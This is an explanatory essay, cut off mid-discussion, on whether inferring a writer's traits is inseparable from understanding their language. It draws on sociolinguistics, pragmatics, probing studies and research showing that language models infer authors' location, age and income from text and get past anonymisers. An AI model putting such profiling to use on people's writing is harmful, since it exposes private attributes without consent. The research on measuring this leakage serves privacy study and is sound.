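# Whether inferring author traits is inseparable from understanding language

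## Author traits, linguistic cues and what counts as understanding

Vocabulary, spelling, grammar and the things a writer takes for granted all vary with region, age, education and work, so an attentive reader can often guess where a stranger comes from or what they do for a living. The same features help the reader work out what the stranger means. Computer scientists call guessing a writer's traits "author profiling". For years it was a specialist task, but the language models behind today's chatbots do it well without special training, which has made people want to prevent it. Linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone could stop a reader, human or machine, from making such guesses without also reducing the reader's understanding.

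### A message from a stranger

Suppose a message reads: "Still marking matric scripts, and the robot by the bridge is out again. I'll come just now, so start the braai without me."

Someone who wants to know whether to light the fire has to understand several South African terms. A braai is a barbecue. Matric is the last year of secondary school in South Africa, and the scripts are its exam papers. The Dictionary of South African English's entry *robot, noun* defines a robot as a set of traffic lights, and quotes a 1973 newspaper writer who thought a visitor from Little Rock might panic at the words "Caution: Robot" painted on a road.

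"Just now" is easy to misread. Americans use it for the very recent past, but South Africans can use it for a little while away in either direction, and the tense of the verb settles which, as the linguist Lynne Murphy explained on a mailing list (Murphy (1999), in *Just Now*). Here "I'll come" means the future, though not the next five minutes. The Dictionary of South African English's entry *now-now, adverb* quotes a school magazine that glosses "now now" as "in a few minutes" and "just now" as "later". So the friend will be a while, and the fire should go on.

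The same 23 words are good evidence about their author, who has almost certainly lived in South Africa, probably teaches or examines at a secondary school, and is therefore probably an adult. The phrase that needs decoding is part of this evidence, since *Just Now* (Frank, 1999), a reply to the same query, cites the Oxford Guide to English Usage for the view that "just now" meaning "in a little while" is peculiar to South African English. The message gives no evidence of the author's sex, and a stranger could not learn the author's name from it.

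Inferring the author's region also helps the reader interpret the message. "Robot" and "braai" make South Africa likely, which gives the reader a reason to take "just now" to mean "later". Inferring the author's occupation helps much less, because marking explains the delay whoever is doing it.

### Terms

An author trait is a property of the writer or speaker, such as region, age, gender, dialect group or occupation. Hovy and Yang (2021), in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, give a similar list for speakers and add that speakers control some signs of these traits and are unaware of others. People hear "howdy" as Texan, but only researchers notice some differences in syntax. A cue is a feature of a text (a word, spelling, construction or reference) that makes a trait or a meaning more likely. The word "robot", for example, is a cue to both a trait and a meaning.

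Trait inference means forming a better-than-chance estimate of an author trait from cues. The estimate may be unstated or unconscious, and it can be wrong in a particular case. Individual identification means naming the person who wrote a text, rather than placing them in a group.

Brain disease can take away the ability to identify individuals by voice but leave the ability to judge what group a speaker belongs to. *Progressive associative phonagnosia* (Hailstone, Crutch and colleagues, 2010) describes a 61-year-old hairdresser who no longer recognised her own children on the telephone but could still judge a speaker's size and gender.

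Comprehension here means recovering what the author meant. Some uses of the term are broader, but this one still requires more than knowing what the words mean. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish an expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses, from the communicative intent behind a particular use. On their account, a listener starts from the conventional meaning and uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to infer the intent.

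*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) treats communication as successful to the extent that the meaning the listener infers matches the one the speaker intended. It defines "context" as everything apart from the utterance itself, including the speaker's identity, and shows that some uncertainty about meaning can be resolved only with context. The message about the braai is an easy case by that measure, because its wording reveals most of the relevant context.

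Nobody can inspect an intention directly, so researchers measure comprehension by correct answers, paraphrases, translations or actions, such as lighting a fire at the right time. This standard applies equally to people and machines, but it doesn't address whether a machine that meets it "really" understands. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained on text alone could not.

### Inside a machine reader

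A language model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called representations, and computes its output from them. People can rarely interpret the individual numbers, so researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as the author's region from the representations. They run many texts through the model, record the numbers, train the probe on texts whose authors' regions they know, and then check its guesses on texts it has not seen.

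*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) shows that even a small part of a model's recurrent state, the running memory that some models update as they read, can contain information about an author's age. An estimator received a sample of values making up 0.174% of the state and never saw the text. Its age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median.

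Those 300 authors, however, were invented users of the discussion site Reddit, played by language models for *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, by Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues. A model assigned a character may make the signs of age more obvious than a real person would. But Yukhymenko and colleagues found, across 18 models, that the synthetic comments supported the same conclusions as real ones.

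A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model relies on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the method's main weaknesses. Probes can also recover a surprising amount of information from randomised models, so raw accuracy means little without a baseline.

A trait can therefore be present at one stage of reading and absent or unused at another. Four stages matter, and a rule or technical fix could apply at any of them.

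| Stage | What it would mean for the braai message | Where a limit would act |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Someone with the right knowledge could guess "South African" from the text | On the text, by rewriting it before anyone reads it |
| Encoded | A probe could read "South African" off the reader's internal state | On the representation, by removing the trait (concept erasure) |
| Used | The guess changes an answer: a chatbot says to expect the friend later, or prices the meat in rand | On behaviour, by requiring the same output whatever the trait |
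| Disclosed | The chatbot tells somebody that the author is South African | On what the system may state |

Removing evidence from a text limits what a model can encode, use or say about the author. Restricting only what the model says leaves the other two possible, so a chatbot that refuses to name the author's region may still encode it and give the price of meat in rand. A rule against using the author's region would also have to specify which uses it covers, since reading "just now" correctly and turning down the author's loan application because of their region are both uses.

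### Three meanings of "inseparable"

People who call trait inference inseparable from understanding can mean different things. The weakest claim is that the same cues carry information about both the meaning and the author, which the braai message is enough to establish. A stronger claim is that whatever a reader does to get the meaning also produces the estimate of the author, as when a reader decides which dialect the author is using and interprets the words accordingly. The strongest claim is that no reader could do either without the other.

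Shared cues do not establish that strongest claim, because someone can use the same 23 words to understand the message without placing its author, or the reverse. A reader whose glossary defines a robot as a traffic light, "just now" as "later" and a braai as a barbecue, but doesn't mention where people talk like this, could light the fire at the right time without knowing where the author is from. A clerk with a list of words marked "South African" but no definitions could place the author correctly without being able to say what is happening at the bridge. A shared process would not establish the claim either, because it would show only how one reader works, and another might work differently.

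There are real cases of something similar in hearing. Gainotti, Quaranta and Luzzi (2023), in *Apperceptive and Associative Forms of Phonagnosia*, describe KH, a 60-year-old professional woman who had always had trouble recognising voices. She failed tests of famous voices and could not learn new ones, but her perception of speech was unimpaired. *A unified coding strategy for processing faces and voices* points to patients with the opposite pattern, such as those with Wernicke's aphasia, who have selective trouble understanding speech.

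One sound wave carries both the words and the speaker's identity, and a person can lose the ability to process one without losing the other. This evidence is at most suggestive for written text, and it concerns recognising individuals, not inferring their region or age. KL, the other patient whom Hailstone and colleagues studied, had lost the ability to recognise voices and also reported growing difficulty with unfamiliar accents. That may count against separating the two abilities, but KL's dementia affected so much else that the case is hard to interpret.

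The glossary reader also has a weakness, because one expression can have several meanings. "Robot" can mean a machine even in South Africa, and "just now" means something else from an American. A glossary that covered all of English would need some way to choose between entries, and the author's dialect is an obvious candidate. The claim that no reader could ever understand a message without inferring its author's background is still easy to refute. It is much harder to say whether a reader could keep understanding every kind of writer without estimating who they are.

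### Why the question became practical

Until recently, researchers mostly built author-profiling systems for one or two traits, usually gender and age, and trained them on labelled examples. In 2023, four computer scientists at ETH Zurich showed that an off-the-shelf language model could profile authors when given only a prompt.

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could tell about eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked each for three ranked guesses per attribute. GPT-4, the most accurate, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2% of the time.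 First-guess accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Staab and colleagues estimated that using the models cost about a hundredth as much as human labelling.

The labels behind those figures were the researchers' own judgements, not the users' statements about themselves. The test kept only the 1,066 labels of which the researchers were at least "quite certain", so it left out any attribute that human readers could not infer. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, not the chance of correctly guessing a random user's income. Those readers could also see which forums the comments came from and could search the web for the hardest cases.

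*Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 experiment, tested the weaker GPT-3.5 on dating-profile essays whose writers had reported their own traits. The model got gender right 86% of the time against a baseline of about 50%, and education right 79% of the time against a baseline of 56%. On sexual orientation, it did worse than it would have by always giving the most common answer.

Staab and colleagues also tested two defences. One was a commercial anonymiser, which deleted place names, personal names, organisations, dates, ages and other details from the comments. GPT-4 still identified the author's location about 55% of the time, down from about 86%. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels, where the author had more or less stated the fact, and by under 8 on the hardest.

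In one of their examples, a commuter complains of getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commuter is in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. "Hook turn" is not a place name, so there is no reason for an anonymiser to remove it, and deleting it would also remove what the commuter was complaining about.

The other defence, the models' own safety training, rarely led them to refuse. Depending on the company, models refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests, and many of the refusals at the top of that range seemed to be reactions to sensitive topics in the comments. Refusing every request would have limited only what the models disclosed, not what they could infer.

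Later models can even name the author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text* that Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55% of some 15,000 unpublished peer reviews. But models can still be wrong about traits. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) documents six frontier models misjudging an author's age with poorly calibrated confidence.

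### Four positions

Four answers to the question are in play:

- Understanding a text requires some picture of its author, so a reader prevented from inferring traits would understand less.
- The conventions of the language and the surrounding text are enough to recover what a text means, whoever wrote it.
- Readers need broad traits such as dialect or region, but they never need to know which particular person is writing.
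- Inference is either unavoidable or harmless in itself, and limits belong on what a reader does with a trait and whom it tells.

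## The case that understanding requires a picture of the author

The glossary reader who can light the braai on time is a problem for the view that understanding a text requires some picture of its author, because a long enough list of definitions seems sufficient. Some linguists reply that part of what a text means is about its author, so a list that left authors out could never be complete. Philosophers and psychologists of language reply instead that definitions give a reader only the possible meanings of the words, and that working out what someone meant by them requires reasoning about that person.

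### Social meaning

Linguists call a sign an index when it points to something it regularly occurs with, as smoke points to fire. An accent is an index of where somebody grew up. In *Indexical order and the dialectics of sociolinguistic life*, the anthropologist Michael Silverstein (2003) reexamined the field's classic examples, treating these links as layered. At the lowest layer, a pronunciation is more common in one group than in another. Once people notice the pattern, they attach opinions to it, and a speaker can then use the pronunciation on purpose to sound tough, local, or well read. *The dialectics of indexical semiosis*, a paper developed from one of Silverstein's lectures, describes how such opinions circulate through the ways people talk about speech.

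Eckert (2012) argues that variation in speech is a system of signs that helps create social distinctions as well as reflect them. On this view, a single form has only a vague meaning until a speaker combines it with others into a style. Eckert calls the range of meanings a form can convey its indexical field. The field of "workin'", for example, includes relaxed, easygoing, lazy, unpretentious and uneducated, while "working" can come across as educated, formal, articulate or pretentious.

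In *A Formal Semantics for Social Meaning*, the opening chapter of a 2023 book, the linguist Heather Burnett defines social meaning as what pronunciations, words and constructions express about a speaker's properties, attitudes and identity. Much of the evidence comes from matched-guise experiments, in which listeners hear one of two recordings that differ only in the feature under study and then rate the speaker. In one that Burnett describes, American students rated every speaker as more educated and more articulate when they used "-ing" rather than "-in'". Precision can also carry social meaning. People who say that a package arrived at 9:03 come across as more intelligent and more pedantic than people who say it arrived at 9.

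Sometimes a listener has to identify the speaker's background before a linguistic form conveys anything. In Kit Woolard's 1980 experiment in Barcelona, native Catalan and native Castilian listeners each liked members of their own group more when they spoke the group's native language than when they spoke the other language. Each group was neutral about members of the other group who spoke that group's native language. When Woolard repeated the experiment in 2007, the choice of language no longer affected likeability.

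If meaning includes what wording suggests about the speaker, the inseparability claim is true by definition but not very interesting. Part of the meaning of "workin'" would be that the speaker is relaxed, or uneducated, and a reader who formed no view of the speaker would miss that part. Recovering what the author meant is a narrower task, because authors do not intend to convey most of what their wording reveals about them. Someone who writes "braai" means a barbecue, even though the word suggests that the writer is South African.

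### Speaker meaning

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of what it takes to mean something. In a 1957 article, he proposed that speakers mean something by an utterance when they intend it to produce a belief or some other response in an audience, and intend the audience to respond that way because they recognise this intention. On this account, someone who puts on a drawl to mock a colleague means something by it, but someone who speaks with an accent they didn't choose doesn't mean anything by the accent.

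An intention belongs to a particular person, and people infer it partly from what that person probably knows and wants. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a former pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and their attendance regular. The reader infers that the teacher thinks little of the pupil's philosophy. That inference depends on the writer knowing the pupil's work and knowing that the reader expects to hear about it. The writer's occupation changes the message here, since the same letter from the department's receptionist might be a sincere attempt to help.

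In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman expressed this kind of reasoning mathematically in the rational speech act model. In the model, the listener imagines a speaker who prefers words that would lead a literal-minded listener to the right answer, and reasons backwards from the speaker's chosen word to what the speaker meant. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) counts it among the most prominent models of how people choose what to say.

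Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may use only one word to pick out an object says "blue". A literal-minded listener would consider the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who wanted the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits only that object, while a speaker who wanted the blue square could only choose between "blue" and "square", which each fit two objects. In the simplest version of the model, speakers choose each word in proportion to the chance that a literal listener would pick the right object. The probability of hearing "blue" is then 1/2 if the speaker wants the blue square and 1/3 if the speaker wants the blue circle. A listener who began with even odds should now give the blue square a probability of 0.6.

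If the speaker is instead a small child who hasn't learned the word "circle", the child would have to say "blue" to ask for the blue circle. The probability of saying "blue" for the blue circle therefore rises from 1/3 to 1, and the probability that the child means the blue square drops from 0.6 to 1/3. The listener should now choose the blue circle. Only the speaker's vocabulary has changed, and the listener's evidence for that is the speaker's age.

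Most of the time, though, the model doesn't require such a fact. It assumes a generic, sensible speaker, so a listener can apply it to anyone who shares the listener's vocabulary. This leaves a gap in any argument from Grice to the conclusion that understanding requires inferring an author's traits. Understanding does require assumptions about the author, but it is often enough to assume that the author speaks ordinary English and is trying to be helpful.

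Burnett adapted the same approach to social meaning. In a social meaning game, the speaker picks a persona, a social type such as the easygoing local or the careful professional, and chooses wording or pronunciation to suit it. In Burnett's games the listener infers only the persona from these choices, but to understand some sentences the listener must also infer the speaker's attitude. For example, adding a swear word before Mike Tyson's name in "Mike Tyson won another fight" expresses strong feeling, but the word alone does not show whether that feeling is admiration or disgust. The listener has to judge from the rest of the sentence, the situation and who is talking.

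### Adding up over possible authors

One line of probability theory captures what these cases have in common:

P(meaning | text) = Σ P(meaning | text, trait) × P(trait | text), summed over the possible traits

For each trait the author might have, the reader multiplies the probability of a particular meaning if the author has that trait by the probability of the trait given the text, then adds up the results.

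Many British writers who call a restaurant "quite good" in a review mean something lukewarm, close to "fairly good", while many Americans mean something warmer, closer to "very good". Suppose, for illustration, that the lukewarm reading is right 80% of the time when the writer is British and 10% of the time when the writer is American. A reader who thinks the two origins equally likely should give the lukewarm reading a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, and guess that the writer liked the place. Suppose the spellings "colour" and "favourite" elsewhere in the review then raise the probability that the writer is British to 0.95. The probability of the lukewarm reading rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.765, and the best guess is now that the writer was not much impressed.

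We can use the same numbers to calculate how much inferring a writer's origin improves a reader's accuracy. Suppose half of the reviews have British spelling and half American, and 95% of each group come from writers of the matching origin. A reader who ignores spelling does best by always guessing the warm reading, which is right 55% of the time. A reader who uses spelling is right 76.5% of the time on the reviews with British spelling and 86.5% on those with American spelling, or 81.5% overall. Knowing every writer's origin would raise that only to 85%.

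There is a gain only if the expression means different things from different writers. Otherwise, the first term is the same for every trait and the second term makes no difference. The rest of the text must also leave the meaning open. If the review continues "but we won't be back", the writer's origin hardly matters.

### Dogwhistles

In the hardest cases, the author relies on part of the audience not having the right picture of them. A dogwhistle conveys one message to most people and another, often a taboo one, to insiders. The number 88 is an example in Oxford University Press' *Dogwhistles* (2024). The same digits can be the year somebody graduated or a Nazi code.

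McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, distinguishes dogwhistles that only identify the speaker from dogwhistles that also change the message. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush referred to the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness. Most listeners heard a platitude. Some Christians recognised a phrase they associate with Jesus and took Bush to be a fellow Christian, but both groups understood the sentence in much the same way. By contrast, when the congressman Paul Ryan talked on the radio in 2014 about men not working "in our inner cities", many people took him to be talking about African American neighbourhoods. A listener who missed that would have been wrong about whom he was describing.

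On McCready's account, listeners start with some idea of how common each persona is and adjust it by how likely someone with that persona is to use the phrase. Suppose one politician in five is an evangelical. A listener who thinks evangelicals are 20 times as likely as others to say "wonder-working power" will be 83% sure that a speaker who says it is one, while a listener who has never noticed any difference will stay at 20%. When the dogwhistle changes the message, the listener also uses the persona to work out what the speaker said. This step is the same calculation as before, with personas in place of British and American origin, and McCready and the linguist Robert Henderson used it to extend Burnett's games to cover the message as well as the persona.

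Simpler explanations leave out the persona. "Inner city" might have a second dictionary meaning that insiders know. McCready objects that a speaker can deny the coded message without contradiction, which is impossible with an ethnic slur, and that insiders don't need the code among themselves. The philosopher Justin Khoo proposes instead that listeners who already believe inner-city neighbourhoods are African American may draw their own conclusion about the people Ryan described. McCready replies that "downtown neighborhoods" should then have the same effect, but it doesn't.

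That reply shows that the particular words matter, but not that listeners use the speaker's persona to work out the coded message, since they could have learned to connect those words with it directly. Henderson and McCready, in *Signaling without Saying*, treat dogwhistles as mainly a matter of social meaning, but *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* points out that dogwhistles, like ordinary statements and unlike a prestigious accent, present the world in a certain way.

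A picture of the author can also make understanding worse. In 2016 the Green Party's presidential candidate, Jill Stein, complained on Reddit about regulators with ties to "big pharma". Many people online accused her of opposing vaccines, although she had said she thought they worked. McCready's explanation is that the phrase is used mostly by people who reject vaccines or favour alternative medicine. If Stein meant what she said, paying attention to her persona led these readers to misunderstand her.

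In some cases, a reader who misses the persona behind a dogwhistle also misses its message. But these personas consist of political and religious commitments, which a speaker can pretend to hold for an audience. A reader who could infer those commitments but not the speaker's age or home region would miss little of the message.

### Predicting the next word

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous number of texts. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that this training rewards a model for inferring what sort of author produced the text so far. Suppose a text refers to the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe this, but to continue the text plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who does believe it would believe.

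Andreas tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and a third believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels, then used a probe to predict the author's type from the network's state at the fifth statement. The probe was right 98% of the time.

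That is about as well as anyone could do. If the two sets are the same size and do not overlap, a careful reader would misplace only authors who believe everything but happen to have drawn all five statements from one set, which occurs in about 2% of articles. Andreas could also steer the network. When he started it from the average state for the first type of author, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

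In this little world, though, an author's type determines everything the author might say. Andreas is interested in authors' beliefs, goals and intentions, not their region or age, and describes the evidence from real models as "narrow slices" of those mental states.

Predicting an author's words also differs from understanding them. A model that has read "colour" will predict better if it expects "lift" rather than "elevator", though the two words mean the same thing. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up traits even when they make no difference to what the author meant. This is a good explanation of why language models encode so much about authors, but it doesn't show that they need all of it to understand the text.

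Later work has strengthened the part about prediction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) derives the same kind of sum for next-word prediction, with hidden concepts in place of author traits. It also connects a trained model's representations to its probabilities for those concepts. The proof assumes that once the concepts are known, the earlier text adds nothing to the prediction. No short list of author traits comes close to meeting that condition, since knowing that a writer is British and 40 barely narrows down the next word.

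In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such probabilities inside six open-weight models. They prompted the models with long strings of letters from 40 artificial processes, each of which switched between hidden states as it produced them. The best possible predictor keeps a running probability for each hidden state. Probes recovered these probabilities from every model, with a fit between 0.83 and 0.99 (1 is perfect) at the best layer. When the researchers replaced the encoded probabilities with unrelated ones, the models' predictions became much worse, so the models were relying on the original probabilities.

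Strings of letters have no authors, however. The model that Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail also needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before its predictions stabilized. Even then, they were typically about as accurate as those of a rule that uses only the last three to five letters. Good prediction alone is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks anything hidden.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing what happens to a reader who cannot infer a text's source. The researchers generated strings of symbols from 32 combinations of grammatical rules and trained several models on them. One model was trained without labels. For the others, half of the training examples had labels naming some or all of the rules behind the string. The researchers then had each model complete unfinished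 strings without labels.

| Labels seen in training | Correct completions after 5 symbols | After 10 symbols | After 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three of the five rules | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five rules | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Probes pointed to a likely reason for the failures. After five symbols, the models that had seen three or five labels could identify the rules in force no better than chance. They had learned to rely on labels to identify the source and could not infer it from so little text. With a longer opening they could, and the difference mostly disappeared. Average prediction error was about the same for all the models, so an overall score would have hidden the worse performance on short texts. The pattern fits the "quite good" calculation, in which the source matters most when the text leaves a lot open, although completing a string correctly is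 not the same as understanding it.

The evidence from human authors is less clear. *Human Language Modeling* (2022) reported that access to an author's earlier posts cut a model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next word, by more than 46%. Earlier posts reveal favourite topics and friends' names as well as traits, so the figure doesn't show how much the traits contributed. *Large Human Language Models* (2023) nevertheless argues that developers should build this kind of human context into their base models.

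*Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) separated information about individual authors from information about groups, using models that are small by today's standards. Training on individual authors' histories helped the models detect the stance or topic of a text. Adding a group attribute to that training, either age or a personality score, made the models worse at those tasks. Age and personality are not dialect, so this result doesn't affect the "quite good" example, but it counts against the idea that any fact about the author helps with the content.

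### From some texts to any suppression

The argument proves that, on some texts, a reader who cannot adjust to the kind of writer will be wrong more often than a reader who can. These texts contain expressions that mean different things from different kinds of writer, and nothing else in the text settles the meaning. Being more intelligent in general would not help the reader, because the missing information is about the writer.

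The claim that any limit on trait inference must damage understanding is much stronger. It depends partly on how common such texts are. If one review in 50 depends on a phrase like "quite good", ignoring spelling lowers accuracy by 26.5 percentage points on that review and not at all on the other 49, or by about half a point overall. Tests on dialect text provide evidence about the real frequency, and experiments on listeners' brain responses provide evidence about whether people take account of the speaker at all, but neither answer follows from the formula.

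The argument also has to hold for each trait separately. A writer's origin affects what "quite good" means, but nobody has suggested that sexual orientation or income does, and a reader who could not guess those would understand the review just as well.

The formula also doesn't require the reader to think about where the writer is from. Someone who had never heard of Britain could learn from reading enough reviews that "quite good" near "colour" is lukewarm about three-quarters of the time, and would do exactly as well as the reader who worked through the sum. A reader could also ask whether the writer would go back.

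The inseparability position is stronger for dialect. Deciding which "quite" a writer is using is very close to deciding which dialect of English the writer speaks, which is itself an author trait. Learning what the writer meant also provides evidence about the writer's dialect. Suppose a reader with no view of the writer's origin asks only about the restaurant and learns that "quite good" was lukewarm. On the same illustrative numbers, the probability that the writer is British rises from 0.5 to 0.89.

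## The case that meaning can be recovered without knowing who wrote it

A reader has to understand a review before treating its "quite good" as evidence that the reviewer is British. The reader needs to know whether "quite" means "fairly" or "very", and a complaint about cold soup in the same review would show this just as well as the reviewer's nationality. This is the main reason for thinking that a reader can understand a text without forming any view of its author.

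### When the text makes the trait redundant

Philosophers say that one fact screens off another when anyone who knows the first would learn nothing more about the matter in hand from the second. Statisticians call this conditional independence. A text screens off a trait from the text's meaning if, for every trait the author might have,

P(meaning | text, trait) = P(meaning | text)

In words, a reader who has the text and then learns the trait has no reason to change the interpretation.

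The note "The pupil was slow to respond" is probably about a child if a teacher wrote it, and about an eye if an eye doctor did. Suppose, for illustration, that each of those probabilities is 95% and that the reader thinks the two occupations equally likely. The chance that the note is about an eye is then 50%, and learning the author's occupation changes it to 5% or 95%. If the note continues "when I shone a torch into it", the chance is about 99% whichever of them wrote it. The longer note is also better evidence that the author is a doctor, but the reader doesn't need that evidence to understand it, because a teacher who wrote the same words would have meant the same thing.

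Sometimes one neighbouring word is enough to show which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. Gasparri (2014), in *Minimal Semantics and Word Sense Disambiguation*, discusses the sentence "A pupil was in the middle of the classroom". People take "pupil" to mean a child rather than part of an eye because of the word "classroom". Gasparri argues that vocabulary and grammar alone can't explain this, since nothing in English rules out an eye in a classroom. People also have to know what classrooms usually contain, but that knowledge isn't about the author.

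The equation can also hold for a reason that doesn't support separability. If spelling revealed every reviewer's origin perfectly, a reader would gain nothing from being told the origin, because they could already infer it from the spelling. But a reader who ignored the spelling would still misread more reviews. Separability therefore requires both that readers gain nothing from being told a trait and that they understand the text equally well without ever using it to estimate the trait.

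Experiments on reviews show how hard it is to establish that knowing an author's traits helps a model classify text. Hovy's *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (2015) reported that information about age or gender consistently improved text classification across three tasks and five languages. *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, 2022) retested this with multilingual BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers trained it further on customer reviews from five countries, making it fill in missing words and predict the author's gender at the same time. Its average score for judging whether a review was positive, neutral or negative rose from 67.0 to 68.6 out of 100. But training on the same reviews without the gender labels raised the score to 68.0, so most of the improvement came from the extra training on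 reviews. The version without labels also did very slightly better at identifying a review's topic.

That looks like screening off, but training with gender labels also left the model no better at predicting gender than training without them. Hung and colleagues concluded that their methods had taught the model little about demographic groups, so the experiment can't show how much such knowledge would have helped.

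### Constructions and the people who use them

Dialect is the hardest trait for the separability position, because the same words can mean different things in different dialects. Defenders of the position can reply that a reader needs to recognise the construction, not the author's group. Many speakers of African American English use an unchanging "be" for things that happen regularly, so "he be late" means that he is usually late, not that he is late today. A reader who knows this can understand the sentence without concluding that the author is Black, and that conclusion may be wrong. Some African Americans who grew up in white communities talk just like their white neighbours, and some white people raised in Black communities talk like theirs.

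Knowing the group doesn't reveal how a particular person will talk, either. The entry *Rural African American Vernacular English/Invariant be as habitual marker* in eWAVE, an online atlas of varieties of English, rates the construction as neither pervasive nor extremely rare in that variety. Rickford (2015) describes a Los Angeles study that recorded 47 examples of it from third graders and four from kindergartners.

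Software can recognise individual dialect constructions. Demszky, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features*, built detectors for 22 features of Indian English, many of which also occur in other dialects. One is the use of "only" after the word it emphasises. "I was there yesterday only" means "I was there just yesterday", though a reader who doesn't know the construction might think the speaker was there on no other day.

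The researchers wrote pairs of short sentences, one with a grammatical feature and one without it, and trained a model to tell them apart. Training on 113 such examples produced an average score of 0.848 across ten features, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Training on 9,392 labelled utterances from real conversations produced 0.842. Neither method needed personal information about individual speakers. Scores ranged from 0.71 for some changes in word order to 0.96 for "itself" used for emphasis, as in "in Delhi itself".

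One test sentence shows why the construction can be more informative than the speaker's dialect. A speaker in the Indian English recordings described people in Hyderabad as "only stuck with their books", using "only" in the ordinary way. The detector trained on sentence pairs correctly found no special construction, while a simple word search and the detector trained on conversations both wrongly flagged one. Knowing that the speaker used Indian English would not have helped, because speakers of Indian English use "only" in both the ordinary and the special way.

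### One speaker, several styles

*Language style as audience design* (Bell, 1984) argues that speakers adjust their style mainly to suit their listeners. Some of the evidence came from newsreaders in New Zealand's public broadcasting system, who switched between stations in the same studios during the day and spoke in a consistently different style on each. According to Wolfram and Schilling (2015), the announcers sounded more British on a national station and more like New Zealanders on a local one, often while reading from the same script. The same person could therefore read the same news with different cues to their background.

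In 1994 the linguists John Rickford and Faye McNair-Knox published a test of Bell's theory, which Wolfram and Schilling describe. It followed an African American teenager, whom they called Foxy Boston, through interviews between 1986 and 1992. She generally used habitual "be" and left out words like "is" more often with two African American interviewers than with a white one.

There were exceptions in both directions. Foxy used relatively little of either feature in one interview with the African American pair. That interview was less relaxed than the others, and she was then at a mostly white high school and had attended programmes that promoted standard English. But she became much more vernacular with the white interviewer when they talked about boys and dating.

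Foxy's race and the meaning of her "be" stayed the same across interviews. Someone who read only the most standard-sounding transcript might guess her background wrongly and still understand every sentence. The forms a speaker uses are still evidence of her traits, though not conclusive evidence. Bell also proposed that the variation within one person's speech derives from the differences between groups, and observed that, with few exceptions, a person's range of styles is no wider than the range between social classes.

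Writers adapt too. An American journalist at a London newspaper writes "colour" because the editors insist on it. To understand the journalist's "quite good", a reader needs to know which variety of English the journalist was using for that phrase. The journalist's birthplace and spelling are only clues to that.

### What a sentence means on its own

Philosophers of language disagree about how much of a sentence's meaning is independent of the speaker. Semantic minimalists, including Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, hold that the words and grammar of a declarative sentence give it a complete content that can be true or false. On their view, only a few words, such as "I", "here" and "now", take their content from the situation, and interpreting them requires plain facts, such as who is speaking and when, rather than the speaker's intentions. Pinder reports that Borg contrasts "word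 reading" with "mindreading".

People can rely on a sentence's minimal content when they know nothing about the speaker's intentions, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity*. On Borg's account, anyone who finds an unsigned note that reads "Mary is ready" can work out, without inferring anything about its author, that Mary is ready for something. They can't learn from the minimal content alone what she is ready for.

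Contextualists think minimal content is too thin to be what people communicate. The minimal content of "There is nothing to eat" is that no food exists anywhere, which is hardly ever what a speaker means. François Recanati argues that listeners routinely add details that correspond to no word in the sentence, such as the kitchen the speaker is standing in. Borg accepts that speakers usually mean more than the minimal content, but argues in *Explanatory roles for minimal content* (2017) that people need it when they decide what a speaker is liable for having said.

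Charles Travis is a more radical contextualist. In an example that Clapp quotes, someone paints a brown Japanese maple leaf green for a decoration. A person sorting leaves by colour could truly call it green, but the same words might be false to a botanist.

If comprehension means recovering what the author meant, the contextualists are right that minimal content falls short of it, but this doesn't show that readers need to know the author's traits. In another version of Travis's example, a woman called Pia says that some painted leaves are green, first to a photographer who wants green leaves for a picture and then to a botanist. People judge the first statement true and the second false, although Pia's age, region and occupation are the same both times. The listener has to know what the leaves are for.

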